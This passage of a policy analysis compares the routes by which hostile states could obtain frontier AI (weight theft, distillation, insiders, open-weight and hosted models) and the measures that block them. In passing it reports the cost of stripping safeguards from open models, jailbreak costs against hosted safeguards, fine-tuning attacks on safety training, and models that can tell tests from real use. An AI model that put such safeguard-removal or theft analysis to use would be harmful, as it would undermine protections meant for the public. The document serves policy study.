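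The sceptics were wrong about Mythos Preview's ability. In CAISI's later tests, it was far better than earlier models at building exploits. This doesn't settle Anthropic's motives, since a company can have a dangerous model and also enjoy the publicity. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits within about five months, so the head start was short.

Mythos Preview became the pattern for "trusted access", in which a company verifies a customer's identity before giving them a less restricted model. Anthropic now offers Mythos this way and sells the filtered version, Fable, to the public. So far this seems to have kept hostile users out. In the cases it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic found only one misuse of its Fable or Mythos models, an attempt to distil a rival model. This evidence is limited because Fable had been on sale for less than three months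 by the end of August and was offline for part of that time.

Trusted access moves the risk to the people and companies on the approved list. The contractors who stole access to Mythos Preview in April already worked for Anthropic's suppliers. A Russian-speaking criminal later attacked roughly 30 AI companies in four days, with the stated goal of reaching an unreleased Claude model. He tried more than a dozen approaches and they all failed, but he did steal several providers' access keys from one AI company. A state could try the same with more patience, or set up a respectable security firm and apply for access.

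The approved list also leaves out people who need the model, much as filters shut out Hugging Face in July. A small hospital or a foreign electricity company may need the model more than a large American software firm does, but is less likely to be on such a list.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Under trusted access, the company decides who may use its strongest model. In June 2026, days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government took over that decision for both models. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", which tells a specific firm that it needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to either model anywhere in the world.

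Until then, export controls had mostly covered things that cross a border, such as chips. The law firm Mayer Brown called it unprecedented to apply them to AI models and to providing access to those models. Under the letter, a Canadian engineer in California would have received an export by typing a question into Fable.

Anthropic couldn't reliably tell its customers apart by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone on the day of the order, as SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reported.

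The order was meant to keep foreign nationals from using abilities that the government considered a threat to national security. The government's reasoning is harder to assess because the letter hadn't been published when lawyers began their analysis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) relied on Anthropic's description, which said the letter cited "national security authorities". SiliconANGLE reported urgent security concerns about the models. Without a published finding, outsiders can't tell whether officials had evidence of an attempt by a hostile state or were worried about what one might do.

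Critics objected to the way the government imposed the order and to its breadth, since it treated citizens of allied countries like those of hostile ones. Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that other AI companies might now need ways to establish their users' nationality. Justin Hendrix called his article in Just Security the next day *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

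The order was also poorly suited to the known cases of misuse. The state operators American companies have caught used false identities, resellers or stolen keys, and none declared a foreign nationality. A nationality rule would mainly have stopped honest foreigners, unless the companies also checked every customer's identity. Such checks might hinder spies, but they would not catch someone using an American customer's stolen key. While the models were off, American defenders could not use them either.

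The case for the order is that the government had little time. If officials believed that a newly released model could help a hostile state attack important networks, issuing a blunt order on the first day was safer than taking a month to write a precise one, and they could relax it once they knew more. Commerce did relax it, first allowing Anthropic to release the models to specific trusted partners and then ending the restrictions on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*. Access returned worldwide on 1 July. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the settlement between the company and the administration as a fragile truce.

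The Commerce Department's order left companies unsure when the government might step in again. An executive order of 2 June had called for a voluntary arrangement for companies to let the government examine leading models before release, and had disclaimed any licensing requirement, but ten days later Commerce imposed one. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An analysis published by Lawfare in October called the result a licensing system in practice.

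## Which route is cheapest and fastest

The cheapest and fastest route depends on what the state wants. A hosted model is the quickest to get but the easiest to lose. When Anthropic switched off Fable and Mythos on 12 June 2026, its customers lost both models the same day, whereas a model on a state's own computers would have kept working. Every other route involves a similar trade-off.

### The six routes side by side

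The table gives published figures where they exist. The figures come from different testers and different dates, and they price different things.

| Route | Cost | Time | Capability reached | Independence | Visibility | Can anyone withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training its own model | $5.6 million for DeepSeek-V3's last run; $216 million for Z.ai's research compute | Under two months for V3's pre-training, after years of earlier models | About 8 months behind (DeepSeek V4) | Complete, apart from chips | No public estimate | No, but chip supplies can stop |
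| Distillation | No public estimate | No public estimate | No public estimate of how much it adds | The student is independent; fresh answers are not | Anthropic traced over 16 million exchanges by February 2026 | Only the supply of new answers |
| Theft of weights | No public estimate | No public estimate | No lag, or ahead of public models | Complete for one version | No public estimate | No |
| Recruiting insiders | No public estimate | 12 months for Linwei Ding's main uploads | No public estimate | Complete, for a state that can use the methods | Google took 19 months to find Ding's uploads | No |
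| Open-weight models | "A few thousand dollars" to strip GLM-5.3 | No public estimate, but only a download | 4 to 7 months behind in hacking | Complete for one version | No public estimate | No, but new versions can stop |
| Hosted models | At least about $14,000 against the strongest safeguards tested | 10 minutes to 7 hours of expert work | Today's best public model, with safeguards | None | Anthropic mapped one campaign in ten days | Yes, at once |

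The cheapest and most expensive routes are clear. Getting past a hosted model's safeguards or removing them from an open-weight model costs thousands of dollars. Training a model costs more than ten thousand times as much, if Z.ai's research compute is a fair measure.

Of the two cheap routes, the open-weight one probably costs less over time. A state pays once to remove a downloaded model's safeguards, but it may have to find a new jailbreak each time a hosted model's supplier fixes the old one. The downloaded model is also cheaper to use. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for the open-weight GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. Those are list prices, and a state that wanted secrecy would also have to buy or rent chips.

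Nobody has published the cost of stealing a frontier model or recruiting someone who works on one. The budgets of up to $1 billion in RAND's security levels describe the attackers a defence should withstand. A theft could cost far less, particularly if the company has made a mistake.

Which route is fastest depends on the starting point. Measured from the day a government decides to act, downloading a model and opening an account are about equally quick. Measured from the day an ability first appears in a released frontier model, the hosted route is months ahead, because a customer can use that model the same day. Distillation takes longer because the state must collect answers and then train on them. MiniMax showed that collection can start within a day of a model's release, but no laboratory has published how long the whole process takes.

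The table has the most gaps for the routes that leave the fewest records. American companies can report what their customers do, but Chinese developers do not report criminal use of their models, according to *Dark models* (Lee, 2026), an opinion article by a researcher at the Institute for Security and Technology. Lee describes an attack on Taiwan's government that the security firm Dream disclosed in August. Up to eight AI agents worked for four days, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. Dream could not determine which model the agents used.

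### Four things a state might want

If an open-weight model already has the ability a state wants, downloading it is the cheapest route and nearly the fastest. Many attacks don't require a newer model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 for each of six releases. In April, Chmura (2026) predicted in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* that attackers would increasingly exploit known flaws that users had not yet fixed. A state can use a model several months old to attack targets that are slow to install updates.

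The fastest way for a state to use today's best public model is through the company that hosts it. The company's safeguards are little obstacle to work that looks ordinary, such as sorting intercepted messages or writing software, but they are a much greater obstacle to hacking and weapons research. For that work, only theft would give the state the same model without the company's filters or records.

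A state can't use distillation or an ordinary account to copy or use a model that its developer has not released, because it can't query the model. It would have to steal the weights, recruit someone with access, or use stolen access of the kind that Anthropic's contractors had for about two weeks in April. All three routes depend on a weakness at one company, and the state can't count on finding one.

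Lasting independence is the most expensive goal. A stolen or downloaded model stays the same unless the state can improve it. Only a state that can train models can keep up without further help, and it still needs chips. Starting from someone else's open-weight model makes this much cheaper, as Singapore found, but the state then relies on another country for the next model to build on.

### How lag works

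Let F(t) stand for the best ability of the leading released models at date t. A route with a lag of L gives the state this ability at the same date:

A(t) = F(t − L)

A state with a six-month lag has in December what the leading companies offered in June. A state that uses hosted models has no lag. A state that steals an unreleased model has a negative lag, because it gets the model before the public does.

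Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 provide a worked example. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios. If Z.ai kept to that timetable, anyone could download them from about 28 August, which was 143 days, or a little over four and a half months, after Anthropic's announcement. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic found the two models about equally good at building exploits. For that skill:

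A(28 August) = F(28 August − 143 days) = F(7 April)

The lag differs for other skills. Barry's broader index shows a lag of six to seven months, and a separate study by Lyptus Research found one of about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder. eWeek reports that, by Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 slightly outscored Anthropic's Mythos 5 on the CyberGym test, which would mean there is no lag in finding known flaws.

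Testers disagree on whether open models are closer to the frontier in hacking or in general ability. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 lagged by about six months overall, roughly level with GPT-5.2 from December 2025, but by four months in hacking. Epoch AI found the reverse, with a general lag of four months since January 2026 and a longer one in hacking. The results probably differ because the testers chose different tests. A reasonable range for the lag in hacking is four to seven months, which is about as precise as the evidence allows.

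Chinese models, open and closed together, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. SemiAnalysis thinks the gap moves in cycles, widening when a leading laboratory makes an advance and narrowing as others work out how it was done. If so, the gap is longest just after an important advance, which is also when a government is most likely to want the new ability.

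These estimates all measure how long ago the frontier was where the follower is now. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes this backward-looking gap from the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will need to reach today's frontier. A government deciding whether to wait for an open model needs the forward-looking gap, which has to be forecast. Even the developers can't predict it well. Z.ai wrote in GLM-5.3's model card that hacking ability had developed faster than the company expected as it scaled up post-training.

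How much ability a lag costs depends on how fast the frontier moves. Lyptus Research measured models by their time horizon, which is the length of task they can complete, counted in the time a person would need. The Decoder reports that this had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024 for offensive hacking. If D is the doubling time, a state with a lag of L has this share of the frontier's time horizon:

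Share = 2^(−L/D)

| Lag | Share of the frontier's time horizon |
|---|---|
| 4.5 months | 58% |
| 5.7 months | 50% |
| 7 months | 43% |
| 12 months | 23% |

A steady lag of 5.7 months would therefore leave the state with half the frontier's time horizon, and the gap would keep growing, from an hour and a half when the frontier is at three hours to six hours when it reaches twelve. Whether that matters depends on the target. A better model elsewhere makes a badly defended network harder to enter only if the network's owner uses that model to repair it.

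Using more tokens on each task can make up some of the difference. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours when it could use ten million tokens instead of two million. At one doubling every 5.7 months, that gain equals about ten months of progress. GPT-5.3 Codex is a closed model, and open ones may gain less from extra tokens. A defender with the newest model can also use more tokens. Still, a patient state with cheap computing power is less far behind than a comparison at equal token budgets suggests.

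### Why the lag changes the value of theft

A thief gains an advantage only until everyone else can download something similar. If the developer keeps a model in-house for a time R before release, open models match it after a further lag L, and the thief finishes copying it at a time T after it was ready, the head start is:

Head start = R + L − T

For a model that is already on sale, R is zero, so the head start can't exceed the lag. Suppose a thief began copying a one-terabyte model on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and an open model matched it 143 days later. With outgoing data capped at 0.1 megabytes a second, copying would take 116 days and leave a head start of 27 days. At half that rate, copying would take 231 days, and the open model would arrive almost three months before the thief finished.

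The stolen model would still have some value, because GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview at building exploits but not at everything. However, a few months' lead over a free download doesn't seem worth one of a state's few top-priority operations, especially if discovery would bring retaliation.

Stealing a model that its developer keeps in-house for six months before release gives a thief up to six more months of head start, or ten and a half in total if the lag after release is four and a half months. If the developer never releases the model, rivals have no outputs to distil and the head start may last much longer. "Model 2", which Anthropic said in August it had no plans to release, is therefore a better target than Anthropic's Fable. Holding a dangerous model back protects the public from ordinary misuse, but it also makes the weights more valuable to steal.

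An end to open releases would raise the value of theft in a different way, because the last open model would fall a month further behind the frontier every month. If GLM-5.3 were the last, a state that relied on it would be about sixteen and a half months behind by the end of August 2027. At the doubling rate above, it would have about 13% of the frontier's time horizon, though it could narrow the gap with further post-training if it had the staff. Without new open models, stealing even a released model would give a state an advantage that it could not get for free by waiting.

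### Three kinds of state

A state with its own AI industry can get most of what it needs at home. *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable systems with open weights. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), written for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, argues that this openness helps China stay near the frontier with limited compute, because wide use of the models leads to improvements, which lead to wider use. By March 2026 developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face alone.

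Such a state is short of compute for experiments. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai together, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Distillation and insiders who know which experiments failed both reduce the compute the state needs, so they are worth more to it than one more finished model. Stealing weights makes sense mainly when the model is well ahead of anything the state's own companies can build.

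China's hackers do not need any of this to be dangerous. Lee describes a Chinese contractor group, which the FBI calls QTFY, that had run large-scale scans of other countries' networks since 2018, years before AI agents could do such work. It worked for a company whose clients included the Ministry of State Security. AI seems mostly to let hackers like these do more of what they can already do. Lee also cites the Taiwanese firm TeamT5, which found that state-affiliated Chinese groups more than doubled their attacks after handing some of the work to DeepSeek and other open models.

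A state with strong intelligence services but little compute has the most to gain from stealing weights, and it has people who might manage it. It can't train a frontier model, so a finished model is more useful to it than a training method, and a few servers can run enough copies for espionage. But it would have to steal new weights each time the frontier advanced. In the meantime it can use hosted models, as the group that Anthropic linked to Russian intelligence did, and accept the risk of exposure.

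A poor state under sanctions will depend mostly on open-weight models. It has no chips for training and may have no experienced model developers, but it needs neither to run published models. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the frontier's general performance within a year. If that also holds for hacking, such a state could have nearly a quarter of the frontier's time horizon on consumer hardware, despite its shortage of more powerful machines. Stolen access keys may also give it some use of better models at other people's expense.

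The poor state also has the least control over its access to AI. If China's developers stopped publishing weights, it could only keep using the models it had already downloaded, while a state with its own industry would still have its companies and a state with good spies could still try to steal weights.

### How one route lowers the cost of another

The six routes are connected in practice. Distillation helps some Chinese developers build their models more cheaply, and several of them then publish the weights. Answers that one company collects from Claude can therefore contribute to a model that a North Korean hacker downloads for free, without going through Anthropic's account checks. Nobody has measured the size of this effect.

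A distilled model may even surpass its teacher. In *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, Lebovic (2026) responded to the White House's April memorandum by arguing that distilled models no longer consistently fall short of the originals, citing the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.1. Reinforcement learning after distillation may make a model better than its teacher in a narrow field.

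Open-weight models make training cheaper because a state can start from one and skip pre-training. The state's developers can also study how the model works and test new methods on it.

Insiders can help with theft as well as with training. An employee with access to the right computers might enable a theft that outside hackers could not carry out, and someone who knows how the developer runs a model could save the thieves weeks of work afterwards.

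Stealing a model's weights would also help with distillation, because the thief could query the model without limit. If the thief or anyone else leaked the weights, the model would become available to everyone.

Models that are good at hacking make theft cheaper, and an open model with hacking skills like GPT-6.2 Astra's may be only months away. If so, each new generation of open models would make the next generation of closed ones somewhat easier to steal. These models also help AI companies find their own weaknesses, and it isn't known whether attackers or defenders gain more.

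Closing one route can push states towards another. Tighter limits on distillation, for example, may push them towards theft. Chip controls make distillation more attractive, since a developer with few chips gains more from training on another model's answers. A measure meant to block one route could therefore change how the routes rank.

### Where the ranking rests on weak evidence

Theft's place in the table is the least certain. There is no confirmed public case of a state stealing a frontier model, so the cells for observed cost, duration and success rate are blank. They would also be blank if a state had stolen one secretly, so they are a poor reason to rank theft low.

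Insider cases suffer from the opposite problem, since the table's only figures come from Ding, who was careless enough to get caught.

Many of the figures come from people with a stake in the result. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on some well-known tests, though UK AISI and CAISI found it significantly below the frontier in hacking. GLM-5.3 cast more doubt on his estimate in August, as most later measurements put the gap at six months or less. Anthropic has an interest in both a reassuring lead and an alarming rival, so it is hard to say which way its estimates would be biased.

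Independent testers provide better evidence, and they broadly agree on a lag of four to seven months for hacking. But their figures come mostly from exercises without defenders, so they don't measure whether an intruder could stay hidden. Bengio and colleagues add that some models can now tell a test from real use, so testers may miss dangerous abilities before release. If closed and open models differ in this, the measured lag could be too long or too short.

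The lag between open and closed models is unknown for biological weapons, so ranking the routes to such a weapon by the hacking figures would be guesswork. A model can practise building exploits millions of times on a computer, with an automatic check on every attempt, which is how Z.ai improved GLM-5.3 so quickly. Most laboratory work can't be checked this way, so open models may catch up more slowly in biology. But they may already know most of what the closed ones know, since much of it comes from published papers. A state would also need laboratories, materials and trained staff, none of which a model supplies.

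## Which measures close which routes

Governments and AI companies rely on six main measures to keep dangerous AI away from hostile states. They secure model weights, control chip exports, limit open release, restrict who may use a hosted model, vet staff, and act against distillation. Each measure targets one or two routes. Nobody has measured most of the effects, so the table gives judgements based on the evidence for each route.

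| Measure | Training its own model | Distillation | Theft | Insiders | Open weights | Hosted models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security | No effect | No effect | Blocks criminals, slows states | Slows copying of files | No effect | No effect |
| Chip controls | Slows | Slows, but makes it more attractive | Limits large-scale use | Makes training methods harder to use | Limits large-scale use | No effect |
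| Limits on open release | Removes a starting point | Removes a possible base model | Makes it more attractive | No effect | Blocks only developers who obey | No effect |
| Restricted hosting | No effect | Blocks it for models the state can't query | Makes it more attractive | Makes it more attractive | May delay the next open model | Blocks most outsiders |
| Staff vetting | No effect | No effect | Slows thefts that need inside help | Slows | No effect | No effect |
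| Action against distillation | Slows firms that depend on it | Slows | Makes it more attractive | No effect | May delay the next open model | Slows, through identity checks |

Three of the six measures make theft more attractive, and only weight security and staff vetting make it harder. Chip controls affect the most routes, because a state needs its own hardware for every route except using a hosted model. But they don't close any route completely, since a few servers are enough to run one stolen or downloaded copy.

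Open-weight models are the hardest to keep from a hostile state. Only a limit on release could block that route, and it would have to bind the Chinese developers who publish the strongest open models.

Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, reaches a similar conclusion about open models in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. The paper examines how well hardware controls, software controls, institutions and legal liability address five threats, including the removal of safeguards and the evasion of sanctions. None of the four covers every threat. Liability, for example, deters companies that can be sued but has little effect on an intelligence service.

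### Why closing one route shifts effort to another

Suppose a state takes the cheapest route that gives it the ability it wants. If defenders close that route, the state moves to the next cheapest, and the defenders gain only the difference:

Gain = cost of the next route − cost of the closed one

Closing a route can delay a state or expose it to more risk, as well as raise its expenses. Misusing a hosted model and stripping the safeguards from an open-weight one both cost thousands of dollars, so closing only the hosted route would mainly delay the state, by leaving it with a model four to seven months behind. Closing only the open-weight route would not affect a state that was content with a hosted model. Closing both would leave it with theft, recruitment or training, which are far harder. A measure that looks useless alone may therefore be worth having alongside others.

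Restrictions have often led to workarounds. According to Just Security, Chinese firms responded to chip controls by stockpiling, smuggling, using front companies and renting computing power in other countries, and each workaround required a new response. When Anthropic banned accounts that were distilling Claude, other accounts replaced them within hours, and one reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Listed Chinese companies have also set up new subsidiaries within weeks to continue restricted business.

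Gomes makes the stronger claim that restrictions can hide dangerous activity as well as move it. Customers who lose access to a monitored service may turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers or models on their own machines, where nobody keeps records. This fits the evidence on espionage, where a government that pushes spies off monitored services sees less of what they do.

Gomes's own evidence for displacement is weaker. In one survey Gomes cites, 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited AI tools, but office workers breaking a company rule are little guide to how spies behave. Gomes also cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Some buyers clearly get round the controls, but to show that the controls fail, one would need to know how many chips the same buyers would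 have bought legally without them.

The substitution argument also has limits in principle, because the next route may be closed to a particular state. North Korea can't respond to the loss of open models by training a frontier model, and a state with weak intelligence services can't count on stealing one. The next route may also be slower, which gives defenders more time.

A simple sum shows how much a delay might be worth. Let H be the time in which owners repair half of the systems that are still exposed to a new kind of attack, and let L be the delay before a hostile state gets the ability. When the state is ready, this share of the systems is still exposed:

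Exposed share = 2^(−L/H)

No public estimate of H covers whole economies, so the values below are only illustrations.

| Time to repair half of the exposed systems | Still exposed after a 4-month delay | Still exposed after a 7-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6% | 1% |
| 6 months | 63% | 45% |
| 24 months | 89% | 82% |

A delay of a few months nearly removes the danger for owners who repair their systems quickly, but hardly helps a power station with old equipment. This calculation assumes that owners know what to repair, and restricted release to trusted defenders is meant to give them that information. The exposed share depends only on the delay divided by the repair time (L/H), so halving the repair time does as much good as doubling the delay.

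### Where the measures work against each other

A US limit on open weights would mostly restrict models that hostile states don't need. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the highest-ranked American open-weight model stood tenth, behind six Chinese models, in the latest independent ranking that the two House committees reviewed. Chinese developers also have reasons to keep releasing open models. Luong argues that wide use of these models in Chinese factories and robots could produce specialised data that American companies can't easily obtain. An American ban wouldn't change that incentive, and it would remove some of the competition.

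The case for limits would still be strong if they could apply to everyone, because nobody can recall a downloaded copy. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) adds that safety tests on the original model reveal little about altered versions. The House report's estimate for GLM-5.3 illustrates this. Bot Mutiny reports that about $4,400 of work reduced the model's refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%.

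Toh and Jain would divide AI systems into three tiers. Models for learning could be open to everyone, models for research would require registration and stricter checks as they became more capable, and only vetted organisations could use frontier models, whose weights would stay closed. A model would belong to the highest tier indicated by its capability, its autonomy, the stakes of its field or its intended use. National institutes would apply the tiers at home, and an international standards body would publish the criteria, much as the Internet Engineering Task Force does for internet protocols. Companies follow internet standards because their products otherwise wouldn't work together. The proposal's weak point is that Z.ai would have no such reason to keep a model closed.

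Restricted hosting can give rival states a further motive to steal a model. Lohn (2026) told a commission that advises Congress on China that China had few motives to steal AI until recently. Leading models now give a tactical advantage, particularly in hacking. Outsiders also can't try a model like Mythos, so stealing it may be the surest way for a rival government to learn what it can do.

This doesn't mean that companies should release such models, since publishing Mythos would have given every hostile state at once what only the best spies might have stolen. But it does affect the order in which companies should act. A company that restricts a model before securing its weights leaves a very attractive target behind defences at about SL3, which are designed to stop criminals. Restricting access is relatively quick, as Anthropic showed in April, while some security measures take years.

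Chip controls may similarly encourage distillation, which Just Security calls a "software-layer adaptation" to the controls. If so, tighter chip controls should come with stronger action against distillation. Lifting the controls might not end the practice, though, since American companies with plenty of chips also distil.

### Will Beijing restrict its own models?

China's government could limit the open-weight route more effectively than Washington could, and it appears to have considered doing so. In July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai restricting overseas access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. On 16 October the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, covering models, agents, computing clusters and information processing, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter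 grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

The draft rules announced in China's Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) would restrict exports of 40 technologies, including some in biotechnology and solar power. They would ban exports of 14, including AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code, and require licences for the other 26, including AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. Comments on the draft were open until 15 November. Until the final rules take effect, companies must register before they sell or license the listed technologies abroad, and must name the recipient and the intended use.

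The ministry's reasons resemble those of American officials. Its spokesperson said such technology could be used against critical infrastructure, the defence industry and government systems, and could endanger everyone's security if malicious actors obtained it.

Yet the draft would do little to stop open release. The spokesperson said companies that open-source AI technology would receive automatic licences almost as soon as they apply, and that technology already in the public domain would stay outside the controls. Hosted access through websites, apps and programming interfaces would also be exempt, but installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's own computers would need a licence.

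These rules restrict selling a model more than publishing it, which is the reverse of what a government worried about proliferation would want. The ban on technology for generating malicious code might prevent the release of a successor to GLM-5.3 if officials applied it to general models that can build exploits. That seems unlikely for now, because the spokesperson described the controls as narrow and said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

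Any tightening might also apply unevenly. The spokesperson promised easier exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body that China supports. A restriction that left governments friendly to China with access would do less to keep dangerous models from the states that worry Washington.

### What the House committees recommend

The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China published their joint report on 20 November, seven months after opening the inquiry. According to the announcement, the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), they examined where Chinese open-weight models come from, how companies obtain them and whether American firms have a cheap alternative. Their case studies were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

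The House Homeland Security Committee groups the 12 recommendations under five headings: building an American alternative, finding out which models are in use, sharing information about threats, penalizing illicit copying, and setting lasting rules with allies. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists several of them. The committees want an American open-weight initiative, a standard for recording where models come from, and an AI bill of materials (a list of the models inside a product). They also want systematic testing of Chinese models and a ban on using them in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. According to Bot Mutiny, the ban would also cover federal systems and allow narrow waivers.

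Most of these proposals concern American dependence on Chinese AI and would do little to stop a hostile state from using the same models. Banning GLM-5.3 at a Virginia water company, for example, would not stop North Korea from running it. The ban might still make the water company safer. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that agents built on DeepSeek's models are 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions, so an attacker might turn such an agent against the organisation that runs it.

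The first recommendation could even widen the route. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, the chairmen want American open-weight developers to have access to federal computing resources and want agencies to use their products. Russia or Iran could download an American open model good enough to replace GLM-5.3 just as freely. Its developer could test it more thoroughly before release or avoid training it to build exploits, but the committees can't promote a strong open model and also control who uses it.

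Replacing Chinese models seems manageable for most users. DoorDash told the committees it had 25 Chinese model families in significant use, which it defined as at least $5,000 in computing costs. Bot Mutiny reports that the company could move most uses to other models almost immediately, though replacing a model embedded in a larger system might take six months.

In October the administration ordered civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products. China's commerce ministry called the order "a typical act of overstretching the concept of national security", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). Reuters reported in November that the White House was considering making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, partly because disclosure would anger Beijing and industry less than a ban. A bill in Congress would promote American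 open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's September report, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

The recommendations on threat sharing and illicit copying apply more directly to hostile states, but they depend on the next Congress. Both chairmen are Republicans, and Democrats take control in January.

### Bills, audits and European law

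*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before Congress in December 2026 that would regulate frontier AI itself. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to run evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in force.

| Bill | Who would test models | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Independent organisations | Government can block dangerous models; no binding federal safety standards |
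| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent organisations | Advanced models need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, limits on the growth of capabilities, liability for a model's unintended actions |

These powers mainly affect what American companies release. They could stop a company from publishing a dangerous American model's weights or delay the model's hosted launch, but they couldn't recall weights that a Chinese company had published. The SAFE AI Act goes furthest because it also requires tests before a company uses a model internally. The government would then know about dangerous unreleased models, which are the most valuable targets for theft, and could press for better protection. Hostile states could try to recruit the evaluators inside the companies, so the evaluators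 would need vetting too.

None of the bills is law, and only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer. That bill would almost immediately give the commerce secretary emergency powers to halt models, but most of its measures would start only after 18 months. If open models keep trailing the leading ones by the lags measured for hacking, they could by then match everything the leading companies sell today and much of what they release next year.

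The voluntary measures will arrive sooner. The law firm Arnold & Porter described in November how companies made commitments to President Trump on 29 September under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Reuters reported in December that the six companies concerned are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, and that minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

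Outside auditors could help most with weight security, which companies now largely judge for themselves. An auditor with access to internal systems could settle the dispute over whether OpenAI and Anthropic meet SL3. The government has yet to publish the standards that will determine whether auditors examine security as closely as model behaviour.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. These rules also apply to Chinese companies that want European customers, which gives the EU some influence over them that the US lacks.

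The EU AI Act covers adapted models less well. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Gomes notes that removing safeguards takes too little computing to trigger new duties for the person who does it. Smaller models that run on ordinary computers can also fall below the thresholds. A foreign intelligence service that downloads a model has no business in Europe that regulators could fine.

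### Openness, denial or resilience

Advocates of open weights begin with the countries that restrictions would hurt. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of them with the chips that AI needs. For most other governments, a downloaded model is the most practical way to have AI that a foreign supplier can't switch off. Gomes also argues that restrictions leave part of the problem unsolved, because safeguards on closed models can fail in the same way. Researchers showed in 2024 that fine-tuning a model through OpenAI's own service could undermine its safety training for less than $0.20. Toh and Jain respond with the good point that the host can detect such an attack and cut the customer off.

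Gomes would build the controls into chips that can prove what they are running, overseen by an international body somewhat like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Such a system might one day distinguish an open model running in a Brazilian ministry from the same model running in a hacking unit. It would do little about hostile states in the near future, because older chips lack the mechanism, smugglers have already delivered many of them, and China makes its own chips.

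The US government's view in 2024 was closer to the open camp's. Toh and Jain recall that the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, concluded that the evidence didn't yet justify restricting open weights, but advised building the capacity to monitor them and act later. This was two years before GLM-5.3 could build exploits about as well as Mythos Preview.

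Security hawks argue that hostile states copy and steal because it costs them almost nothing. Mahmood (2026), who testified for the America First Policy Institute, described an "illicit campaign to acquire American AI capabilities". Just Security makes a more detailed case for sanctions. It cites a Federal Reserve analysis that put the US share of the world's high-end AI computing capacity at about 74% and China's at 14%, and argues that distillation lets Chinese companies get round this advantage. It proposes staged sanctions with clear conditions for lifting them, which would give the companies a reason to stop.

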